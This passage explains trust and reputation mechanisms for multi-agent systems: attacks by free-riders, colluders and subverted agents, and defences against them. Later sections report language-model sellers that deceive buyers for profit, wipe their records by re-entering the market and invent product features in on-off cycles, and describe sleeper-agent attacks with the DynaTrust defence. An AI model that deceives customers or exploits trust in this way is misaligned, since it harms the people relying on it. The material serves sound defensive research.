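Agents that trust one another can also form an *explicit trust community*, which has a membership list and a manager. *Trusted Community* (Klejnowski, Bernard and colleagues, 2013) describes its life cycle. An agent considers forming a community when it is doing badly alone, for instance because it has to ask many others before one accepts its work. The founders agree on who should join and elect one of themselves as manager. The manager then invites promising outsiders and expels members that misbehave.

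Members of the community promise to work for one another and in return can skip checks that take extra computation. If outsiders have every piece of work computed twice to catch fake results, members can finish the same jobs with half the computing power. Members can also share information that an outsider might exploit. For example, a free-rider that knew how an agent chose its workers could make itself look unsuitable to avoid being asked.

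The manager is an ordinary agent that has its own jobs to get done, so other members do its share of the computing while it runs the community. If some members leave, the rest have fewer partners and more administrative work, which may drive out more members. The manager can try to keep a dissatisfied member by giving it fewer duties, but another member then has to take them on.

Skipping checks also gives attackers a reason to join. Klejnowski and colleagues warn of agents that behave well only until the community admits them, so the manager has to keep watching members it already trusts. *Comparison of Surveillance Strategies to Identify Undesirable Behaviour in Multi-Agent Systems* (Edenhofer, Stifter and colleagues, 2016) uses simulations to compare ways of choosing whom to watch. Of the 100 agents, 70 accepted every job and 30 were "sloppy", accepting between 50% and 90% of the jobs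 offered to them, depending on the run. The manager expelled a member after observing three offences.

The manager got almost the same results whether it watched members at random, in a fixed order or by a lottery without repeats, and all three methods worked better when it watched 30% of members at a time instead of 10%. When it concentrated on members with low reputations, watching 30% instead of 10% made little difference, and performance dropped noticeably only at 2%. In grids with several communities, choosing by reputation worked significantly better than choosing the members that others had accused most often.

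An explicit community protects its members well against attackers outside it, because members can work with one another until the attack is over. But it can form only while agents still trust one another. Colluders with fake reputations can also join, and Kantert reports that communities they join usually dissolve quickly.

### Trust breakdown

Isolation can spread from attackers to the agents that are trying to isolate them. Kantert, Edenhofer and colleagues (2015), in *Defending Autonomous Agents Against Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems Using Norms*, describe how a large group of free-riders can cause a *trust breakdown*, in which reliable agents stop cooperating with one another:

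1. Many free-riders join at once. Newcomers start with a reputation above 0, because otherwise nobody would work for them and honest newcomers could never get started.
2. The free-riders send out jobs and refuse all requests. Reliable agents notice this and stop working for them.
3. The free-riders keep asking, and give a bad rating each time an agent refuses.
4. The reputations of reliable agents fall until other reliable agents start to refuse them too. These refusals earn more bad ratings.
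5. Every agent ends up computing its own jobs.

Suppose each reliable agent receives ten requests per round from other reliable agents and accepts them all, earning ten ratings of 1. It also earns a rating of −1 each time it refuses a request from a free-rider. Its reputation falls below the cut-off of 0 if it refuses more than ten of these requests. With eight refusals, its reputation is (10 − 8)/18, or 0.11, and the others will still work for it. With twelve, its reputation is −0.09.

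In the next round, reliable agents also refuse one another, so each refuses 22 requests and its reputation drops to −0.55, ignoring the forgetting factor. Even if all the free-riders then leave, each reliable agent refuses the ten requests it gets from the others, and its reputation falls to −0.63. The breakdown now continues without any attackers, and according to Kantert, systems usually don't recover from this state by themselves.

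Under the grid's standard rules, an agent isn't penalized for refusing a requester whose reputation is below a certain threshold. This gives agents some protection, but not during a sudden attack, because free-riders can make many requests before their reputations fall that far.

Kantert notes that a breakdown can also start without malice, when components break or agents have more work than they can finish, because a busy agent's refusals look like a free-rider's. The language-model agents showed a milder version of this reaction when they re-checked all their partners after one failure.

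### A manager that changes the rules

During a breakdown, each agent sees only that others refuse its requests, so it cannot tell whether it has met a few bad partners or the whole system has stopped working. In Kantert's solution, the agents elect a manager for the entire grid. This *norm manager* changes the published rules for which actions earn good or bad ratings, and the agents enforce the new rules when they rate one another. The manager cannot give orders because the agents belong to different owners.

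The manager collects the ratings and builds a graph of which agents trust each other. It also sorts agents by reputation into three groups: above 0.5, between 0 and 0.5, and below 0. A large middle group suggests an attack or an influx of newcomers. If nearly all agents are below 0, trust has probably broken down. The manager can use the graph to find agents that are still reliable, because early in a breakdown most bad ratings come from attackers, while reliable agents continue to rate one another well.

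The manager then raises the threshold below which agents may refuse a requester without a penalty. In the example above, the twelve refusals would no longer count, and the reliable agent would have ten good ratings and no bad ones. Agents still earn good ratings for accepting such requests, so they can help newcomers if they want to. Kantert generally prefers to remove penalties or raise rewards rather than add penalties, because a new penalty can cause a breakdown if most agents break the rule.

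Kantert reports that this approach let the grid recover from breakdowns caused by large groups of free-riders. More detailed simulations, in which 100 newcomers of one type joined 200 adaptive agents, show how it changes the treatment of newcomers. The table gives the average number of steps until the grid had isolated the attackers or fully integrated the good newcomers. Computing one job took 1,600 steps.

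| Newcomers | Workload | Usual threshold | Raised threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riders, until isolated | High | 8,842 | 1,931 |
| Free-riders, until isolated | Low | Not isolated by 145,000 | 8,038 |
| Egoists, until isolated | High | 3,034 | 1,609 |
| Egoists, until isolated | Low | 41,178 | 1,600 |
| Adaptive agents, until integrated | High | 6,722 | 8,946 |
| Adaptive agents, until integrated | Low | 6,837 | 18,375 |

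The raised threshold worked especially well when the workload was low. Agents then have spare capacity and are probably more willing to help requesters with doubtful reputations. But good newcomers had to wait longer, by 33% under a high workload and 169% under a low one. The manager should therefore lower the threshold again once the attackers are isolated.

If the manager fails, the grid keeps running under its existing rules. But the manager can choose only among rules and settings that the designers provided, and it must learn by trial and error which ones work. It also needs most agents to follow its rules, so it fails when colluding attackers are in the majority, as they were in one of Kantert's rendering tests.

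### Avoiding attackers in a sensor network

Kantert also tested isolation in a simulated network of small battery-powered sensors. A sensor's radio reaches only its neighbours, so sensors relay each other's readings to a central station. A malicious sensor can advertise a good route and then discard everything it receives. Under RPL, the standard routing method in the experiment, the sender doesn't detect this because the station doesn't confirm receipt.

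In Kantert's version, sensors number their packets, and the station adds a count of the packets received from each sensor to its routine messages. Each sensor can then calculate what share of its packets arrived through its chosen neighbour and update its trust in that neighbour:

new trust = α × old trust + (1 − α) × share delivered

All neighbours start with a trust score of 0.5. If α is 0.8 and a neighbour with a score of 1 starts discarding everything, its score falls to 0.80, 0.64, 0.51 and then 0.41. After four updates, the sensor would prefer a neighbour it has never tried.

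In one test, attackers discarded packets for a limited period. Under two standard ways of choosing routes, delivery fell to about 30% and stayed there until the attack ended. With trust scores, delivery recovered to above 95% within about 60 packets of the start of the attack, while it was still going on. The sensors did this using their own scores, without the manager.

The manager became useful after the attack. The sensors had switched to longer routes that avoided the attackers, and because these routes worked well, they did not switch back. They kept making about 107 transmissions instead of the earlier 80, which drained their batteries faster. When the manager detected that delivery was stable, it instructed sensors to send one or two packets through a neighbour with a potentially shorter route. If all the packets arrived, that neighbour received a good rating. If not, the sensor kept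 its current route and could try again later. These trials brought transmissions back to about 80.

### Finding colluding groups

Trust scores work less well when attackers praise one another. Suppose ten free-riders each receive nine fake good ratings per round from the others in the group and five bad ratings from agents they have refused. Each has a reputation of (9 − 5)/14, or 0.29, so the other agents never cut them off. No single agent can see the cause, but a manager who sees everyone's ratings can look for groups that mainly praise their own members.

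Kantert, Kauder and colleagues, in *Detecting Colluding Attackers in Distributed Grid Systems*, tested this in 2016 with 90 adaptive agents and ten free-riders that pretended to work for one another. They used *Markov clustering*, which finds groups by simulating a flow along the links of a graph. Each agent starts with a list of the shares of its flow that go to the others. The method repeats two steps:

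1. Let the flow take two steps at once, which spreads it to the neighbours of neighbours.
2. Raise every share to a power, such as 2, and rescale the shares so that they add up to 1 again. Shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

The second step strengthens heavy flows and weakens light ones. After enough rounds, the links between groups disappear and each remaining cluster is a group.

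The researchers applied the method to three graphs, showing who had worked for whom, who trusted whom, and which pairs trusted each other. They also tried another method, affinity propagation, on the graph of mutual trust. They scored how well each approach gathered the members of a group into a cluster of their own, with higher scores being better:

| Method and graph | Colluders | Adaptive agents |
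|---|---|---|
| Markov clustering, mutual trust | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Markov clustering, one-way trust | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Markov clustering, work done | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Affinity propagation, mutual trust | 0.48 | 0.84 |

These scores are hard to convert into a number of colluders caught. The formula printed in the paper would give a perfect grouping a score of 0, so it probably contains a mistake.

Mutual trust may work best because it removes one-sided links. Kantert's thesis sets the strength of a mutual link to the lower of the two agents' trust in each other. A free-rider may trust an agent that worked for it, but that agent stops trusting the free-rider once the free-rider refuses a request in return. Their link then weakens, while the colluders' links to one another stay strong.

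A tightly connected group may be an explicit trust community rather than a group of colluders, since members of both work mainly for one another and give one another good ratings. To tell them apart, the manager has to look at how the group treats outsiders. Colluding free-riders receive little trust from outsiders because they do nothing for them. They could hide by doing some real work for outsiders, but this would reduce what they gain.

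The 2016 experiment tested only detection, with one group size and one pattern of collusion. Acting on the results would require a rule for how certain the manager must be before it isolates a whole group. Clustering also takes longer as the network grows. Kantert found the running time acceptable for up to 50,000 agents and suggests that larger systems could update the previous grouping instead of starting again each time.

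### Isolating honest agents by mistake

A strict scoring rule can isolate an honest agent without any attack. With a failure penalty of w, an agent of reliability r has a long-run score of r/(r + w(1 − r)), which is below a cut-off c when:

w > r(1 − c)/(c(1 − r))

If an agent is right 90% of the time and the cut-off is 0.3, the penalty limit is 9 × 0.7/0.3, or 21. With a higher penalty, the agent eventually falls below the cut-off even when performing normally. If harder tasks lower its success rate to 80%, the limit drops to 9.3.

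A penalty below the limit may still be too high, because scores fluctuate around their long-run values. With a penalty of 10, the agent that is right 90% of the time has a long-run score of 0.47, but if the forgetting factor is 0.9, one failure lowers that score to just under 0.30. The system then isolates the agent, which gets no more tasks and cannot raise its score. With a forgetting factor of 0.99, the same failure would lower the score only to 0.45, but the system would also react more slowly to an agent that had become unreliable.

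Lowering the penalty to 3 helps a lot. Even with a forgetting factor of 0.9, the agent would have to fail five times in a row to fall from its long-run score of 0.75 to below 0.3. An agent that fails one task in ten will do this about once in 110,000 tasks on average. In a busy system with thousands of agents, some honest ones will still be isolated this way, so the system needs a way to bring them back.

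Other mistakes come from how the system defines a failure. While working on their proof, Steghöfer and colleagues found that a requester could record two failures for one request, first when a free-rider didn't answer in time and again if a refusal arrived later. An honest agent with a slow connection could be penalized in the same way. Double-counting would raise the failure penalty from 11 to 22, which is enough to exclude the agent in the example. The researchers suggested ignoring any refusal that arrives after the requester has recorded a timeout.

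They also argued that a busy agent should not lose trust for refusing work, since the requester is better off asking an agent with more time. But a free-rider can falsely claim to be busy. In Kantert's system, an agent accused of refusing work can defend itself by telling a third party which agents' jobs it is computing. The third party could check this with those agents, although colluding agents could confirm each other's false claims.

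### Ways back for isolated agents

The simplest policy is *permanent exclusion*. In the experiments by Edenhofer and colleagues, a member that the manager expelled could not rejoin that community for the rest of the run. This stops an attacker from returning under the same identity, but it also keeps out honest agents expelled by mistake.

The system can reduce such mistakes by letting old offences lapse. Edenhofer and colleagues tested lapse times from 250 to 10,000 steps. At 250 steps, the manager expelled almost nobody, because by the time it detected a third offence, the first had already lapsed. Longer times led to more expulsions, but increasing them beyond about 5,000 steps brought little further improvement.

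Their experiments did not include agents that refuse work only rarely. Suppose such an agent receives a request every 100 steps, the manager sees a tenth of its refusals, and the run lasts 200,000 steps. The table shows the estimated chance that the manager expels the agent if refusals occur at random.

| Offences lapse after | Member refuses 30% of requests | Member refuses 3% of requests |
|---|---|---|
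| 250 steps | 5% | Almost 0% |
| 5,000 steps | Almost 100% | 6% |
| Never | Almost 100% | 94% |

If offences never lapse, even a very good member will eventually collect three. A lapse time of 5,000 steps separates the two members well. An attacker that knew the lapse time could stay in the community by spacing out its offences, but it could then do less harm in any given period.

A *second chance* is a small trial, like the one or two packets in the sensor network. An honest agent can return as soon as it passes, and each failed trial does the system little harm. But an attacker can also fail as many trials as it likes without penalty, or pass one and attack again when the real traffic returns.

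*Probation* requires more evidence. The system gives the isolated agent several low-risk tasks, checks every result, and readmits the agent if it does well enough. If the agent must get at least five of six tasks right, one that is right 90% of the time has an 89% chance of passing, while one that is right 30% of the time has a 1% chance. The system should limit the number of attempts, because the weaker agent would have about a 10% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. A capable attacker can pass by doing the six tasks honestly, so probation only makes it do some useful work before each return.

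How much work an agent must do to regain trust depends on how the system treats its old record. In Steghöfer and colleagues' model, which counts the whole record, an agent with 30 refusals needs 70 completed jobs to bring its score back to 0 if α is 0.3. Under Kantert's formula with a forgetting factor of 0.95, twelve jobs are enough. In either case, another agent has to offer it work. Steghöfer and colleagues note that when cooperative agents are scarce, others will ask even known free-riders for help. A free-rider that has changed its behaviour can use these requests to regain trust.

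With *slow decay*, a bad score recovers over time even if the agent does no work. In the shared-memory system for language-model agents, for example, an agent isolated at 0.1 would reach a cut-off of 0.3 after an idle month, whether or not anyone had repaired it. An attacker can therefore regain a passing score by waiting. Slow decay is safer if it leads only to probation, where the agent must show it is reliable before it gets its old responsibilities back.

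All these policies assume that an isolated agent keeps its identity. If attackers can whitewash their records by returning under new identities, harsh readmission terms fall mainly on honest agents that keep their names. Edenhofer, Tomforde and colleagues proposed attaching trust marks that an agent cannot remove or counterfeit, modelled on the scents by which ants recognise their nestmates. Such marks would stop an agent from hiding its record while it keeps its identity, but not from starting again under a new one.

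## What happens when a trusted agent is subverted

An attacker that takes over a trusted agent inherits its good record, along with the work and authority the agent has earned, so the attacker doesn't need to whitewash a bad record. The attacker might steal the agent's credentials, change the model behind it, or plant an instruction in something the agent reads.

### Why a good record does not reveal a change of aim

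A trust score summarises what an agent did in the past. Suppose two agents each have 98 successes and no failures, and an attacker takes over one of them overnight. Both still score 0.99 the next morning, and any formula would score them equally because their records are identical. A longer record would only make the trustor more certain of how the agent behaved before the attack.

In Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms, an attacker who takes over a trusted agent changes its willingness but not its competence. The agent can therefore keep doing good work for as long as that suits the attacker.

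The most trusted agent is usually the most valuable to take over. *Flow-based reputation* (2012) shows this for systems that give more weight to ratings from agents with good reputations. The damage an agent can do with false ratings is proportional to its own reputation, so an attacker gains by building a reputation before attacking those of others. Taking over an agent with a good reputation saves the attacker this work. In joint decisions, too, subverting the strongest voter does the most harm.

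When a trusted agent is subverted, its wide permissions and the light checks on it multiply the damage. Suppose a newcomer may risk $1 per action and the trustor checks every action, while a trusted agent may risk $99 per action and the trustor checks one action in a hundred. If both turn hostile and lose their permissions at the first failed check, the newcomer costs the trustor $1 and the trusted agent costs it $9,900 on average.

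### How many failures it takes to lose trust

Suppose the agent with 98 successes now fails every task, and the trustor detects every failure. After n failures, its beta score is 99/(100 + n), which first drops below 0.5 at the 99th failure. A failure penalty of 3 changes the score to 99/(100 + 3n), so 33 failures are enough. A forgetting factor of 0.9 lowers the score even faster, because all the agent's past successes together then count for only about as much as ten recent ones.

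| Scoring rule | Score after 98 successes | Detected failures needed to fall below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic beta model | 0.99 | 99 |
| Failure penalty of 3 | 0.99 | 33 |
| Forgetting factor of 0.9 | 0.92 | 7 |
| Both | 0.92 | 3 |

As an agent's trust score falls, the agent loses permissions with high thresholds before its score reaches the low cut-off for isolation. In the basic model, the first detected failure lowers an agent's score to 0.98, so the agent loses a permission that requires 0.99.

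These figures count only detected failures. If the trustor misses a failure, it will usually record a success. When checks catch only 10% of bad actions, an agent that always acts harmfully appears to succeed 90% of the time, and its basic beta score settles at 0.90. With a failure penalty of w, such an agent eventually falls below 0.5 only if the checks catch more than 1/(1 + w) of its bad actions. This threshold is half with no extra penalty (w = 1) and a quarter with a penalty of 3.

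Even the strictest permission allows some harm before it ends. Suppose each harmful action costs L, checks catch a share d of them, and the agent can take k more actions before a verdict arrives. If the first detected failure ends the permission, the average loss is:

loss = L × (1/d + k)

Suppose each action by a subverted agent loses $100 (L), each failure has a 0.5 chance of being caught (d), and verdicts arrive 10 actions late (k). The expected loss is then $1,200. Catching every failure would reduce it only to $1,100, while getting verdicts immediately would reduce it to $200. Limiting the loss from each action to $10 would reduce it to $120 with the same checks. The harm from a subverted agent therefore depends mainly on how soon the trustor detects a failure and how much damage a single action can do.

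### On-off conduct

An agent can also mix good and bad behaviour to keep its score above the cut-off, which is called *on-off conduct*. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) explains that this works because trust systems have to tolerate some honest errors. In a video-sharing network, a poor connection can damage a piece of video that an honest computer sends. A malicious computer can therefore send corrupted pieces at a rate the system tolerates.

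The paper's remedy is to make trust fall faster than it rises, for example with a failure penalty. Suppose the cut-off is 0.75. In the long run, an agent can fail one task in four and stay trusted under the basic beta model, but only one in ten with a penalty of 3. This weakens the attack but doesn't prevent it. An attacker that fails one task in ten gets the same score as an honest agent that fails as often by accident, but the attacker will choose the tasks where failure does the most damage.

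Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that a malicious agent can always find a cycle of good and bad behaviour that exploits FIRE and three other kinds of trust model indefinitely. No single fixed cycle could do this against another model, AER. They also proved that the number of good actions needed to regain a given level of trust rises with every cycle.

Fast forgetting helps to detect agents that alternate between good and bad behaviour, but it also helps them regain trust. In simulations for *A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks* (2018), a score that favoured recent behaviour fell quickly when an attack began and recovered quickly when the attacker paused. Likewise, in the beta model with a forgetting factor of 0.9, ten failures in a row lower a long-standing good agent's score from 0.92 to 0.37, but 34 successes bring it back to 0.90. Without forgetting,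 ten failures would lower the score of an agent with 98 successes only from 0.99 to 0.90, but the agent would need 990 more successes to recover.

Recent designs still address this problem. *Trustworthy mobile edge caching* (2026), which deals with servers that share stored data, slows the growth of trust so that a few good transactions cannot earn a high score. An attacker that has to build its own reputation must therefore behave well for longer each time before exploiting it. This helps less when an attacker takes over an honest agent, because that agent has already earned a high score.

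If the trustor prefers high-scoring agents strongly enough, an attacker may get only one chance. *ReDS* (2012) examined attackers that alternate between good and bad behaviour among computers that help one another find files. When users learned quickly from bad results and strongly favoured computers with good reputations, the attacker attacked once and was effectively never chosen again. When the preference was weaker, it could attack a substantial share of searches. A strong preference works well when a failed search does little harm and there are many other computers to ask. It protects poorly when one attack can empty a bank account, and it will also exclude honest computers after a single fault.

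Measuring trust once and never updating it is the worst arrangement. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), language-model agents set their trust in one another during a warm-up period. An attacker that answered correctly during the warm-up and then turned malicious succeeded 61% of the time with Qwen3-235B and 95% of the time with GPT-OSS-120B. Both rates were well above the attacker's success rates against agents that used no trust scores. Occasionally updating the trust scores at random times after the warm-up restored much of the protection. The test was a worst case, since a real attacker might not know when the warm-up was happening.

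### Reputation lag and betrayal at high stakes

*Reputation lag* is the delay between an agent's bad action and the fall in its score. *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (2011) warns that an agent can cheat without limit during this period, because other agents have not yet heard about the cheating. If a subverted programming agent delivers 20 pieces of faulty code a day and customers take a week to notice, it will have delivered 140 before the first complaint. A failure penalty cannot prevent this, because it has no effect until someone reports a failure.

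An agent can also behave well on low-value tasks and then betray the trustor on a valuable one, as the men with the fake painting tried to do on eBay. In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) examined how cheaters can defeat trust and reputation systems in electronic markets, and later researchers have used their work to define both this tactic and reputation lag.

Weighting outcomes by value makes such a betrayal count for more. If an agent completes 98 jobs worth $1 each and then steals $1,000, its score drops from 0.99 to 99/1,100, or 0.09. But the score was still 0.99 when the trustor decided to risk the $1,000. To prevent the loss, the trustor would have to limit the size of the job or ask for a record of similar jobs.

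An agent that no longer needs its reputation can exploit all the trust it has earned at once. *A Dynamic Framework* calls this a sudden exit, as when a seller cheats as many buyers as possible before leaving the market. An attacker who controls someone else's agent is in much the same position, because the ruined record harms the agent's owner. The threat of a bad score may therefore do little to deter the attacker, though the bad score still limits how long the attack can last.

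### Cunning agents in the desktop grid

Before language models were used as agents, Kantert tested on-off behavior in the Trusted Desktop Grid. A *cunning* agent worked for others until its reputation reached an upper limit, then stopped cooperating until its reputation fell to a lower limit. It set the lower limit high enough that the others still accepted it.

Kantert simulated 100 well-behaved agents, plus 50 cunning ones in runs with an attack. The elected norm manager looked for groups of cunning agents in the graph of who trusted whom. It found them in every run, after 24,920 steps on average, about 16 times as long as one job took. The test made detection easier than it would be in practice, because the manager's classifier had to recognise only this one type of attacker.

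The manager then allowed agents to refuse work from inconsistent requesters without a penalty. Kantert measured consistency as follows, where p is the share of good ratings by weight, q is the share of bad ones, and reputation is p − q:

consistency = 1 − p × (1 − reputation)² − q × (1 + reputation)²

Well-behaved agents had an average consistency of 0.9999 and cunning ones 0.06, and the new rule required at least 0.8. Since p and q add up to 1, the consistency formula simplifies to (p − q)², the square of the reputation, so it adds no new information to the reputation score. For an agent with a positive reputation, the rule was therefore just a much stricter reputation cut-off, of about 0.89.

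| Average speedup | Well-behaved agents | Cunning agents |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 11.74 | – |
| Attack | 5.29 | 5.23 |
| Attack, with the new rule | 6.75 | 2.49 |

The last row understates the effect, because Kantert introduced the rule a third of the way through each run and averaged over the whole run. By the end, the cunning agents' speedup was below 1 in every run, so they would have done better working alone.

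The simulation did not test how the rule treats honest agents that sometimes fail. If all ratings have the same weight, an agent with 90% good ratings has a reputation of 0.8 and a consistency of 0.64, so others could refuse its jobs without penalty. Kantert recommends using the rule only until the attackers are isolated, partly because honest agents sometimes have good reasons to change their behaviour.

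### Language-model sellers

Language-model agents can use some of these tactics without being told to. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, by Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), describes a simulated market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running the older model GPT-4o. Over ten rounds, each seller chose whether to make good or poor products and how to advertise them. Buyers found out the true quality only after paying, then left a positive or negative rating.

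| What the seller makes and advertises | Cost | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good product, advertised as good | $4 | $8 | $4 |
| Poor product, advertised as poor | $2 | $3 | $1 |
| Poor product, advertised as good | $2 | $8 | $6 |

The researchers told sellers to maximise profit but did not tell them to cheat. In one set of runs with ratings as the only safeguard, 26% of the products that sellers listed were poor ones advertised as good. Sellers also wiped their records by re-entering an average of 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller. The prompt made both options easy to find by stating that sellers could advertise any quality, giving the profit from lying as an example, and listing re-entry among the available actions.

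Lei and colleagues also report how often sellers said they would exploit specific weaknesses. The figures were 100% for cheating in the final round, 63% for re-entry, 23% for betrayal at high stakes and 16% for reputation lag. These statements are weaker evidence than the sellers' actions because each question described the weakness and offered two answers, one of which was to exploit it. The question on high stakes asked whether sellers would cut prices to build a reputation, although the market did not let them set prices.

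Bad ratings also had no effect on sales, because buyers had so much money that every listed product sold. A seller with the standard budget could earn $54 a round by passing off nine poor products as good, but only $16 by selling four good ones honestly. The sellers were therefore more honest than a pure profit-maximiser would have been. The study shows that language models will deceive buyers for profit without being told to, but it does not show that they can get around a reputation system that affects their sales.

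In other runs, sellers could attach an $8 deposit to a claim of good quality. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and receive the deposit if the claim was false. If buyers challenge false claims with probability p, a lie with a deposit earns an average of 6 − 8p dollars, less than the honest profit of $4 when p is above 1/4. Sales of falsely advertised products fell from 45.8 per run to 14.0, and buyers' total benefit nearly doubled. When the researchers sent sellers a message about a price war, the deposit made little difference, and false sales were 9.8 per run without it and 8.0 with it. These averages are rough because each condition had only five runs and results varied widely between runs.

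Unlike a score, a deposit can compensate the victim, and it makes lying costly even in the final round. It is less likely to deter an attacker who has taken over someone else's agent, because the deposit belongs to the agent's owner.

### Penalties that grow with reputation

A flat penalty may be too weak for the agents that people trust most. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a marketplace that cannot check sellers' claims and sees only customers' complaints. Customers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so each lie draws fewer complaints. Their method, CARP, makes up for this by increasing the penalty with the seller's reputation r:

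penalty = c × (1 + λr) × (complaint rate − τ)

The constant c sets the strength of the penalty, and τ is a small allowance for mistaken complaints, so the penalty is zero when the complaint rate is below τ. In the experiments, λ was about 3.6 and τ about 0.075. With these values, if 17.5% of buyers complain, a seller with a reputation of 0 loses 0.1c and one with a reputation of 1 loses 0.46c.

Without the adjustment, the most trusted seller would face about 22% of the expected penalty for the same lie. That figure comes from the researchers' assumptions about how trust affects complaints, not from measurements of real customers. A marketplace would have to audit some sales to find the right value.

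Yang and colleagues tested the method with four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini, that wrote product listings in competition with one another. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 96% under a beta score and 91% under a flat penalty. Neither of these alternatives allowed for mistaken complaints.

The penalty reduced the sales of dishonest sellers but hardly changed what the models wrote. The models became more honest only when the researchers also added a short reminder after each fall in reputation to reconsider what might have caused it. Even then, sellers went back to inventing product features once their reputations recovered, so their conduct was on-off, apparently without any plan to exploit the score. Keeping the reminder after the first fall stopped the cycle. Invented features then made up about 20% of what Llama added to its listings and 16%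 of what Gemma 3 27B added.

A marketplace can impose the penalty on any seller, but it can add the reminder only to agents whose prompts it controls. An attacker that has taken over an agent could also remove the reminder. The larger penalty would still make the agent's score fall faster.

Nojoumian (2017), in *Rational Trust Modeling*, recommends almost the opposite. A seller with a long history gains more trust from good behaviour and loses less from bad behaviour than a newcomer does. This discourages whitewashing, because a seller that changes its name gives up those advantages. However, it also means that an established agent keeps others' trust for longer after it is subverted. A designer could keep most of the deterrent to whitewashing by letting established agents gain trust faster while penalising them at least as heavily as anyone else.

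### Harm passed through a trusted agent

An attacker may not need to take over a trusted agent to exploit the trust placed in it. If a trusted agent repeats what a less trusted one told it, the next agent may judge the claim by the trusted agent's score. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, describe how one agent's mistake can pass down a chain because each agent assumes that what it receives is valid. They also warn that an agent with wide permissions may carry out an action for another agent that could not do it itself. Their paper catalogues threats and does not measure how often either problem occurs.

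Suppose 40% of an unreliable agent's claims are false, and a trusted agent that summarises them removes half of the false ones. Out of 100 claims, the trusted agent passes on 60 true ones and 20 false ones, so a quarter of what it repeats is false. If the trusted agent's own record is 95% correct, a reader that relies on its score will expect only 5% of these claims to be false.

When the errors are discovered, the trusted agent's score may fall while the source's score does not. The harm also grows if several trusted agents repeat the same claim, because a joint decision may treat their reports as independent confirmations even though they all rely on one source.

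To prevent this, a system can keep each claim's origin attached to it and use the source's trust score until someone has checked the claim independently. The system can also check each action against the permissions of both the agent that made the original request and the agent carrying it out. Both measures depend on records that the agents cannot rewrite, because a summary can easily leave out where a claim came from.

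### DynaTrust

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, March 2026) is a defence designed specifically for sleeper agents in groups of language models. It checks the instructions that agents send one another, in four steps:

1. A small language model reads each instruction. If it is confident that the instruction is harmless, it lets it through.
2. Otherwise, a jury of other agents reviews the instruction. The system chooses jurors that have high trust scores and whose roles match the subject.
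3. The system updates the sender's trust score, using a beta model with a large failure penalty. Instructions on critical tasks count for more.
4. If the score falls below 0.3, the system isolates the agent and starts a copy in its place. The copy has the same role and abilities but none of the original's memory.

Each juror rates the instruction's risk from 0 to 1 and states how confident it is. A rating above 0.85 counts as a vote that the instruction is harmful. Each vote's weight is the juror's trust score multiplied by its stated confidence, and the final risk is the harmful votes' share of the total weight. For example, a juror whose trust score and confidence are both 0.9 has a weight of 0.81, about the same as two jurors with weights of 0.40 combined.

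Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on programming tasks with four frameworks for building groups of agents. They ran each framework with five models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Some of the programming agents behaved normally until a trigger appeared, then sent harmful instructions or code. The tests included five ordinary tasks for every trigger. The table averages the results over the five models.

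| Framework | Attacks blocked without trust history | Attacks blocked by full DynaTrust | Range across models | Harmless tasks flagged by full DynaTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL | 79.8% | 91.2% | 86.3–96.4% | 1.9% |
| AutoGen | 78.8% | 91.2% | 85.4–95.8% | 2.4% |
| MetaGPT | 80.4% | 92.9% | 88.5–96.1% | 2.7% |
| ChatDev | 81.7% | 93.9% | 88.2–99.0% | 2.5% |

AgentShield, an earlier defence that judges each message separately, blocked 48.7% of attacks on average. Isolating agents after a single offence blocked 94.8%, slightly more than DynaTrust, but the agents completed only 66.5% of their ordinary tasks. With DynaTrust they completed 84.9%, almost the same as with no defence. Most of the protection came from reading the instructions, since DynaTrust still blocked about 80% of attacks without any trust history. Adding the history raised that figure by about 12 percentage points and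 reduced false alarms from 6.6% to 2.4%.

The attacks were based on AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful requests that many models are trained to refuse, so they were easier to recognise than a careful attacker's would be. A subverted agent could instead send an instruction that looks routine, such as a request to pay an invoice into a different account. The first model and the jury would have little basis for rejecting it without the correct account number.

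DynaTrust gives every agent a trust score of 1 at the start. This avoids delays for honest newcomers, but a new agent has full trust before it has done anything. If attackers could add agents freely, their Sybil identities could qualify for juries immediately. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the defence fails if colluding agents dominate the jury for a subject. A single sleeper agent with a clean record could also sit on juries and vote with full weight until its trigger appeared.

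Isolation can also be slow. In a 100-turn example with 20 attacks, the agent's score dropped at turns 7 and 34 but fell below 0.3 only at turn 69. The scoring rule has no forgetting factor, so a longer clean record would delay isolation further. If a failure counted ten times as much as a success, an agent with 98 successes on equally important tasks would fall below 0.3 only after 24 detected failures. The jury could still block individual instructions in the meantime, but any it missed would go through.

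Replacing the agent with a copy helps if the cause was a hostile instruction in its memory, because the copy starts without it. In the example, the copy's trust score reached about 0.95 within three turns, and it blocked an attack at turn 89. But if the fault is in the model itself, such as a trigger that someone trained into it, the copy will have it too. The experiment could not show this, because the researchers generated the attacks with a separate model and the copies were clean. An operator who suspects the model would have to replace it with a different one and recheck any other agents that use the suspect model.
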